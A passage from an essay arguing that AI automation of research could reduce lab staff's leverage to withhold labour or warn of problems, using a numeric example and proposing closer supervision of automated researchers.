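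But this is an estimate of what Anthropic would lose without its AI, not what it would lose if its researchers walked out. If researchers still choose the experiments and notice when results are wrong, faster tools could make each of them more valuable. Suppose a team produces 100 units of research a year, and AI could do 20 per cent of it without them. If they all leave, the lab loses 80 units. If AI then doubles the team's output to 200 units and could do 60 per cent of that alone, the lab still loses 80. If it could do 90 per cent alone, the lab would lose only 20. The team's leverage falls only if the amount AI can produce alone grows by more than the team's output does.

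Leverage could therefore hold steady for a while and then fall quickly. It would probably fall sooner for people whose work is easy to specify and check, since METR's estimate of the speed-up covers tasks of that kind. People who decide what to build, or whom governments and customers trust, may keep their leverage longer.

Automation would also affect warnings that don't depend on withdrawing labour. A former employee can still publish an argument or testify after AI has taken over the work, just as Boisjoly could testify whether or not Thiokol needed him. But if a lab needs only 50 people instead of 500, fewer people will see what goes wrong, and managers can choose those 50 more carefully. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project limit what automated researchers may do and supervise them more closely as they speed up the work. This would keep some people in a position to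 notice problems.

Staff who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early, but the strongest evidence may come later, from systems no lab has built yet.
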